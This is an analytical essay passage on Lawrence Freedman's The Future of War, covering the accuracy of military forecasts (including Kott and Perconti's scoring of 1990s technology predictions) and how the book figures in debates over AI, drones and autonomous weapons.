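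Governments can also prepare without knowing whom they will fight. In the 1950s Burton Klein, an analyst at RAND, recommended flexibility. One way to achieve it was to buy forces with many uses, such as an aircraft carrier and its escorts. Another was to build prototypes of many weapons and put only a few into production, so that the country would learn what worked before it had to choose. According to the Modern War Institute, Rosen told West Point cadets in September 2017 to work out how the United States would fight instead of predicting whom it would fight.

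Klein's approach fits Freedman's scepticism because it reduces the harm a wrong forecast does. Rosen's is harder to put into practice, since how an army fights depends partly on the enemy. American planners in 2003 had a clear idea of how they would fight in Iraq, but the insurgents chose a different kind of war.

### Famous failures and error rates

None of these examples, on either side, shows how often forecasts of war are wrong. Freedman chose his cases because they were influential or revealing, and he did not count the forecasts he left out. If a historian finds fifty failed forecasts from a period and all the others came true, the failure rate is 83 percent if writers made sixty forecasts in total, but only 5 percent if they made a thousand.

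The sample probably leans towards failure, because people remember the expert who called something absurd just before it happened and forget the official who correctly predicted another year of peace between two neighbours. Lists of successes are selective too. Wells made so many predictions that some were likely to come true, and a critic who cites only the tank and the atomic bomb leaves out the rest. Scales also gave no count to support his claim that forecasters fail "virtually without exception".

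### Scores for the forecasts of the 1990s

For technology forecasts there is a count, and some of Scales's own predictions are in it. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, looked for works published between 1990 and 2000 that described warfare in 2020. Both men worked at the US Army Research Laboratory. They dropped works that were too vague or had a different date, and kept five sources:

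- a 1996 magazine article by Richard Newman
- a 1996 report by Michael Vickers for a Washington defence institute
- Michael O'Hanlon's book *Technological Change and the Future of Warfare* (2000)
- papers from Scales's Army After Next project, some of which looked ahead to 2025
- *The War in 2020* (1991), a novel by Ralph Peters, an army intelligence officer

They took 81 statements from these, including one that a robotic ground vehicle would serve as a scout. They left out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, purely naval or air systems, and anything too secret to check in public sources. They also removed the forecasters' caveats, so "may be available if research succeeds" became "will be available".

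A statement counted as true if, by 2020, any advanced country had built the system and proved it in tests, offered it for sale or used it, even experimentally. Ten senior civilian scientists from the Army judged the statements independently, each in their own field. At least four of them scored each statement, giving 0 for false, 1 for true and a fraction for partly true. Where they disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view, giving extra weight to the judges who knew the field best.

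The average score was 0.76. Kott and Perconti also report that 66 of the 81 statements, or 81 percent, were at least half true. If half marks do not count, their figures give 59 statements, or 73 percent. The results varied a good deal by type of technology:

| Type of technology | Average score |
|---|---|
| Sensing and information collection | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
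| Weapons against targets out of sight | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
| Vehicles and other platforms | 0.66 |
| Weapons against visible targets | 0.50 |

The 38 statements about information technologies averaged 0.87 and the 43 about physical ones averaged 0.65, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. Richard Albright had earlier found the same pattern in forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000: about 80 percent of those on computers and communications were right, compared with fewer than half in other fields. He argued that computers were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters had a reliable trend to follow. Extrapolation, which Freedman treats as a source of error, seems to have worked well here.

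Part of the gap may come from how Kott and Perconti assembled the list. The lowest-scoring group includes one forecast that electromagnetic guns would arm an aircraft and another that no aircraft or ground vehicle would have them. It also includes a similarly conflicting pair about lasers. At most one forecast in each pair could be entirely true, which pulls the average towards a half however predictable the technology was.

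The overall score also depends on a generous test. Kott and Perconti contrast their result with a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, who found that only 14 percent of forecasts looking eleven or more years ahead succeeded. But the two figures measure different things, because Fye's team counted a forecast as a success only if its date was off by no more than 30 percent of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. For a forecast made in 1995 about 2020, the technology had to arrive between mid-2012 and mid-2027. A drone that entered service in 2005 would pass Kott and Perconti's test but fail Fye's.

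A bigger gap, which Kott and Perconti acknowledge, is that they did not count technologies that appeared without anyone on their list predicting them. They consider such a miss as serious as a false prediction, because an enemy may have the weapon first. In War on the Rocks, Kott nevertheless argued that decisions about military research should rely on such forecasts, since they are right "about 70-80 percent of the time". Relying on them seems reasonable for deciding which research to continue, but it gives no protection against surprise.

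O'Hanlon's review of his own book shows how much a miss can matter. In 2000 he rated 29 technologies by how fast he expected them to advance before 2020. He predicted revolutionary change in two (computer hardware and software), high change in eight and moderate change in nineteen. In 2018 he kept nineteen of these ratings and revised ten. He judged all eight "high" ratings wrong, because seven of those technologies had advanced only moderately and change in robotics had been revolutionary. He also raised radar and missiles from moderate to high.

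This is a score of 66 percent. Someone who had written "moderate" beside all 29 technologies would have scored 83 percent on O'Hanlon's revised ratings, but would have missed computers and robotics. O'Hanlon's forecast was more useful because he identified two of the three revolutions in advance. Readers can learn little from a percentage of correct answers unless they know how well a lazy guess would have done, and Kott and Perconti give no such comparison.

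O'Hanlon thinks his broad argument held up, since most military technology changed gradually, but he names two failures. He underestimated robotics because he examined technologies one at a time and did not see how small, cheap computers would improve all the others. The wars after 2001 also gave the American military urgent reasons to develop armed drones. He correctly predicted that computers would improve enormously, but not how vulnerable they would make the armies that depended on them. He suggests this vulnerability may have been the most consequential development of the period.

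O'Hanlon's verdict also depends on when he gave it. Laird (2026) reports in *The Drone Wars and the Impact Force* that O'Hanlon now speaks of a "close fight revolution" when discussing the wars in Ukraine and Iran.

### From weapons to wars

The scores do not show that anyone can predict how a war will go, because Kott and Perconti deliberately left out forecasts about the conduct of operations, although they thought many of them remarkably good. Their test also did not require a weapon to have worked in a real war, because they believed that technical progress and politics "deserve to be forecasted separately".

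The forecasts of the 1990s support that separation. Forecasters scored best on sensors and electronic warfare, and *Joint Vision 2020* relied on the same kinds of technology. The technologies largely arrived, but the expected quick and decisive victories did not follow. Peters's novel is an even clearer example. Kott and Perconti praise the "uncanny accuracy" of some of its technology, but in the plot American troops fight Japanese-armed forces in Soviet Central Asia, and the Soviet Union broke up the year the novel came out.

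Outcome forecasts are harder to score than forecasts that a technology, such as a robotic scout, will exist. Before historians could agree on whether the United States won in Iraq, they would have to agree on what it was trying to achieve. Wars between states are also rare, and Schake argues that each is so unlike the others that nobody can treat them as a sample. She goes too far, because some questions about war have plain answers, such as whether two named countries were at war by a certain date or whether the fighting lasted more than a year. But the forecaster has to commit to a date and a probability beforehand, and few of the writers Freedman discusses did so.

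## How the book is used in arguments about AI and war

### Robots, drones and AI in the book

AI takes up little of *The Future of War*. Freedman covers robots and drones in one chapter of Part Three. The chapter opens with Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, as Mike Gallagher notes in Schake's roundtable. *The Economist* warned that although Freedman discusses AI, exotic technology is not his main purpose.

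In his introduction, Freedman treats AI as the latest in a series of inventions that upset established ideas about battle. His list starts with machine guns and submarines, includes radar and nuclear weapons, and ends with AI.

Freedman's grasp of the technology is sometimes weak. He writes that a swarm of robots needs central control, but each robot in a swarm can respond to its surroundings and to the robots near it. This matters in war because an enemy can stop a centrally controlled swarm by destroying the controller or jamming its signals. He also says little about the spread of precision weapons, although Iran and its Lebanese ally Hezbollah could already hit distant targets accurately when he wrote.

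Freedman writes that technology often "encouraged a fantasy of a war that was fast, easy, and decisive", a passage quoted in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Future of War*. He was writing about earlier inventions, but this is the sentence in the book that applies most directly to AI. In 2023, the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee took it up while studying autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them. According to the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), the chairman, Lord Lisvane, began his questions to Freedman with the remark and asked whether any fantasies about these weapons needed dispelling.

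### How readers have applied the book to new technology

The reviewer for E-International Relations writes that confident predictions about AI in future conflicts are common, and that readers should bear Freedman's work in mind when they meet these "doom-laden forecasts". The reviewer argues that AI and drones will probably play a part in future wars, but that a planner can learn from this only how a war might be fought, not who will fight it, or when, where and why.

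This is a good reason to doubt forecasts of outcomes that rest on technology alone. But the reviewer groups predictions about AI with predictions about which countries will fight and which crisis in the Middle East will start a war, though these need different evidence. The reviewer also relies on Scales's harsh verdict as if it were Freedman's own.

The American military theorist Frank Hoffman draws nearly the opposite lesson in *Healthy Skepticism about the Future of Disruptive Technology and Modern War*, a talk he gave at West Point in November 2018. He describes Freedman as a sceptic who has seen too much optimism and too little humility, and adopts his advice to treat forecasts sceptically but seriously. Hoffman then predicts a "7th Military Revolution", in which AI and robotics will change states and societies as well as armies. Freedman thinks forecasters announce this kind of great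 break too readily.

Hoffman believes in a technological revolution but does not promise quick or easy victories. He expects people to go on directing wars, and he thinks AI will add new kinds of confusion when machines fail or an enemy corrupts their data. He also worries that governments will start minor wars more readily if they can send robots, because they will expect little political risk.

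Hoffman was more cautious about dates. He put autonomy beyond narrow, specific tasks at least a decade or two away, which means 2028 at the earliest. It came sooner in ordinary software, where by 2026 a single general-purpose AI model could write programs, analyse data and operate other software without its makers rebuilding it for each job. Forecasters who worry about hype can also expect too little, but it is too early to say whether Hoffman did, because he was talking about military machines, which have to work under fire with poor information.

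In Schake's roundtable, Heather Roff criticizes a doctrine she calls "technology saves". She sees it in the Third Offset Strategy, a Pentagon plan of the 2010s to stay ahead of other powers through AI, robotics and advanced materials. She argues that when poorly equipped Chinese troops defeated American forces in Korea, the Americans decided they needed more technology instead of questioning their reliance on it. She objects that the Third Offset depends on countless supporting technologies and assumes that enemies will resemble the United States.

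Roff's caution is close to Freedman's, but she does not take it from him, because she thinks he neglects the wars that best support it. Her examples therefore add to his evidence. Victory in the 1991 Gulf War encouraged advocates of the revolution in military affairs, but the planners she describes had no such success.

In the same roundtable, Saku Panditharatne gives the most hopeful reading of the book. She borrows a theory from the economic historian Carlota Perez, who divides each technological revolution into an early period of invention and a later one in which society learns to use the inventions. Panditharatne argues that war surprises people most in the early period. She thought that by 2018 businesses understood fairly well how to use computers and the internet, so the future of war should be easier to predict.

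Later events count against this idea. Freedman told the Lords committee in 2023 that drone use in Ukraine had not developed as people anticipated, and that ChatGPT's arrival had been a shock. Panditharatne could answer that AI has started a new revolution, but then her theory would help only people who know which period they are in.

Jason Manosevitz, a CIA analyst who reviewed the book for the agency's journal, accepts its warning against technological "silver bullets" but rejects giving up on prediction. He wants analysts to work out whether and how drones and cyberwarfare change war. This seems the most practical response, because a government that refuses to make forecasts about AI still has to decide what to buy.

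### A robot through the breach

Roff quotes one forecast about military robots that was specific enough to check. In 2015 Robert Work, who as deputy secretary of defense was the main advocate of the Third Offset Strategy, said that if the first one through a breach in ten years' time was not a robot, "shame on us". A breach is a gap that attackers force in a wall or line of defences, and the first soldier through it is in great danger.

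Work was urging the Pentagon to build such robots, so his remark fits Freedman's description of forecasts that are really prescriptions. Taken literally, it cannot be proved wrong, because he said only that the Pentagon should be ashamed if no robot goes first. To score it as a technology forecast, one has to decide what would count as success by the end of 2025.

An easy test of the forecast is whether any army had sent a robot into an assault ahead of its soldiers. Ukraine passes, since its Khartiia brigade reported a December 2024 attack near Lyptsi, in the Kharkiv region, that used ground robots and aerial drones but no infantry. Kott and Perconti would presumably have marked the forecast true, because they counted experimental use by any advanced country as success.

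Work's forecast fails the harder test of whether robots usually went first, since soldiers in Ukraine were still clearing trenches and buildings on foot in 2025. He was also speaking about American forces, which fought no large ground assault in those ten years that could have shown what they would do. He was right about what robots would be able to do but premature about how armies would fight. Even a fully correct forecast would not have predicted who wins, because an army can get a robot through a breach and still lose the war.

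### Freedman on AI since 2018

Freedman has been modest about his knowledge of AI. When The Strategy Bridge asked him what form classical warfare would take in an age of autonomous systems, he replied, "I just don't know," and added that most wars are crude and fought with whatever weapons are available. In his June 2023 essay *Does Artificial Intelligence Change the Nature of War?*, he disclaims special expertise on the technology and proposes to judge its effect by thinking about war as a violent duel as much as about the quality of the AI.

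His evidence to the Lords committee a month earlier shows what he means. He worried about technological determinism, the belief that new technology dictates how armies will fight. He also worried about the old faith in a first blow, which new technology often revives because it seems to make possible what earlier methods could not achieve.

Freedman argued against technological determinism, saying that new technology adds to older ways of fighting rather than replacing them. Some Ukrainian soldiers fought almost hand to hand in trenches while others used tablets and satellite links to direct artillery. Even excellent information does not help an infantry company much if its guns have no shells.

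Freedman cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 as evidence against the idea that a first blow can decide a war. Many people had expected a cyberattack to black out the country. Russia attempted one, but it failed because the defenders knew it was coming and had prepared. Russia also knocked out a satellite service that Ukraine used for communications, but SpaceX replaced it with its own network, Starlink. Both episodes support Freedman's view that an enemy who survives the opening attack will find a way to recover, though they are weaker evidence about an attack that nobody expects.

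Drones followed a similar course. By May 2023, Freedman said, jamming had made some of the more sophisticated ones problematic, and soldiers were adapting cheap commercial models that they could afford to lose. He thinks the more important contest in an arms race is the daily one between one side's weapon and the other side's effort to neutralise it, and that people misunderstand arms races when they picture countries racing to build the same thing.

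Freedman expects AI to work best on narrow problems with plenty of reliable data, and air defence is his main example. In the Battle of Britain in 1940, people took reports from radar stations and observers, moved markers around a table and decided which squadrons to send. Israel's Iron Dome now does much the same job against rockets by computer. It calculates where each rocket will land, ignores the harmless ones and assigns interceptors to the rest within seconds, which leaves no time for a person to approve each decision.

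He said that commanders who take the initiative by attacking must keep people involved, because nobody should make such bold decisions based on a computer's output. He worried about systems whose answers nobody can trace back to the data, and about leaders who escalate a war because someone has fed them false information. He also recognised that AI could help a commander check whether a target is legitimate.

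Freedman then made his own forecast, saying he did not think people would allow AI systems to take offensive decisions by themselves. That depends on choices governments have yet to make, and he himself explains the difficulty of predicting the future by its dependence on such choices. Another point in his evidence that morning is a reason to doubt the forecast. He said that years of enthusiasm for banning and clearing landmines had not stopped armies from laying huge numbers of them in Ukraine. Jamming also gives armies a reason to use drones that find their own targets, because these drones do not need a radio link to an operator.

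When a committee member asked whether any drones in Ukraine were choosing their own targets, Freedman said, "It just does not happen." His evidence was that all the available footage showed human operators. That was weak evidence for such a firm answer, because armies choose what footage to release. His answer also describes early 2023, and both sides have since fitted some drones with software that steers them over the last stretch after an operator has picked the target. A person still makes the choice, so these are not fully autonomous weapons, but they bring such weapons closer.

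### King and decision support

In *AI, Automation, and War*, Anthony King (2025) makes the fullest case for seeing military AI as an aid to human judgement. King, a professor at the University of Exeter, opens with the futurist Ray Kurzweil's 2005 prediction that machine superintelligence would arrive within about three decades. He then turns to what armed forces have done with AI over the past decade. According to India's World's piece of the same title, he interviewed 126 people from armed forces, defence ministries, think tanks and technology companies, including some in the United States and Britain.

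King concludes that AI will not automate war. Armies instead have decision-support systems, software that sorts data and proposes plans or targets to a human commander. According to the University of Exeter's account of his book launch, his main examples are AI helping staffs to plan faster, conduct cyber operations and, above all, find and strike more targets, more quickly and at greater depth. To make it work, civilian technicians have moved into military headquarters to work alongside officers. King calls the resulting partnership between armed forces and technology companies a military-tech complex.

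In Jacobin, Ioannis Kalpouzos notes that King rejects even the popular phrase "human-machine teaming", because it treats the software as equal to the people who use it.

Freedman (2026) welcomed King's book in his Foreign Affairs review, *AI, Automation, and War*. He stresses that King explains the development of military AI by social and political factors, not by the technology alone, and he found the book's grounding in current military practice refreshing. He also takes up King's point that armed forces now depend on companies such as Microsoft and Palantir, whose global commercial interests complicate their relations with governments. As an example, Freedman had told the Lords committee that Musk, who had kept Ukraine connected through Starlink, also limited its use for attacks into Russian territory.

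King's interviews are good evidence of how armies use AI now but weaker evidence about the future, because people who work with today's systems know their faults better than they know what the next ones will do. Anyone who concludes from the past decade that AI will remain a tool for human commanders is extrapolating from the recent past, which Freedman lists among forecasters' usual mistakes.

Simona Soare, a panellist at the launch, challenged King on this point. She had run extensive experiments and simulations with armed forces, and she thought AI might soon filter information so thoroughly that it would frame, and perhaps determine, what a commander thinks. A commander who sees only three options selected by a system still makes the final choice, but the selection has already settled most of the decision. King's distinction between supporting a decision and taking it would then describe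 legal responsibility better than control.

Air defence is another difficulty for King's thesis. Freedman himself writes that Iron Dome leaves no room for human intervention once rockets are in the air. People decide in advance when to switch it on and what it may shoot at, but the system selects each target automatically. One narrow area of war is therefore already automated, and the dispute is about how far automation will spread.

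### Quick victories and fast progress

Freedman's history gives good grounds for doubting that AI will make wars short. His reasons do not depend on any particular technology. Enemies adapt, older weapons and ammunition still matter, and a government may refuse to give in after its army has lost a battle. Anyone who claims that AI will deliver victory in days has to explain why these reasons would not apply, and Brown and Singh's confidence in superior technology does not explain this.

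These reasons have little bearing on how fast AI improves, since an enemy can't disrupt a rival's research the way it can jam a drone. Forecasts of AI progress are technology forecasts, and Kott and Perconti's count of predictions from the 1990s is a closer record for them than Freedman's. In that count, predictions about information technology did much better than those about vehicles and weapons. This doesn't prove that today's AI forecasts are right, since they concern a different technology and some are far bolder. But generals' expectations of short wars in 1914 are the wrong evidence for dismissing them.

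Freedman's own remarks show how easily forecasts of AI progress get mixed with forecasts of war. He told the Lords committee that AI progress might peak, because large models need so much electricity and so many advanced chips, and because enthusiasm for AI had risen and subsided before. He gave no date, and no peak had come by late 2026. The ChatGPT he was discussing invented facts when it ran out of material, while its successors could work for hours on their own and prove theorems that specialists had failed to prove. But we cannot infer from this progress how long a war between two countries with such systems would last.

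Rapid progress could still weaken part of Freedman's case. At the same hearing, the Bishop of Coventry asked him about warnings from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and others that general intelligence might be closer than people had thought. Freedman agreed that a general capacity was developing, but repeated his rule that AI suits specific problems with large amounts of data. That rule described the systems of 2023 fairly well. If AI becomes reliable on broad problems with poor data, commanders will have reason to hand over to it much more than air defence.

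Someone who expects AI to make war decisive could argue that one side's systems will find new methods faster than the other side can adapt to them. Past wars can't be used to test this, because no army has had such systems. But the argument works only if the enemy has nothing comparable, and it covers only the fighting. In Iraq in 2003, the worst trouble came after the Iraqi army had collapsed. Better AI might have warned the occupiers, but the warning would have helped only if their governments had acted on it.
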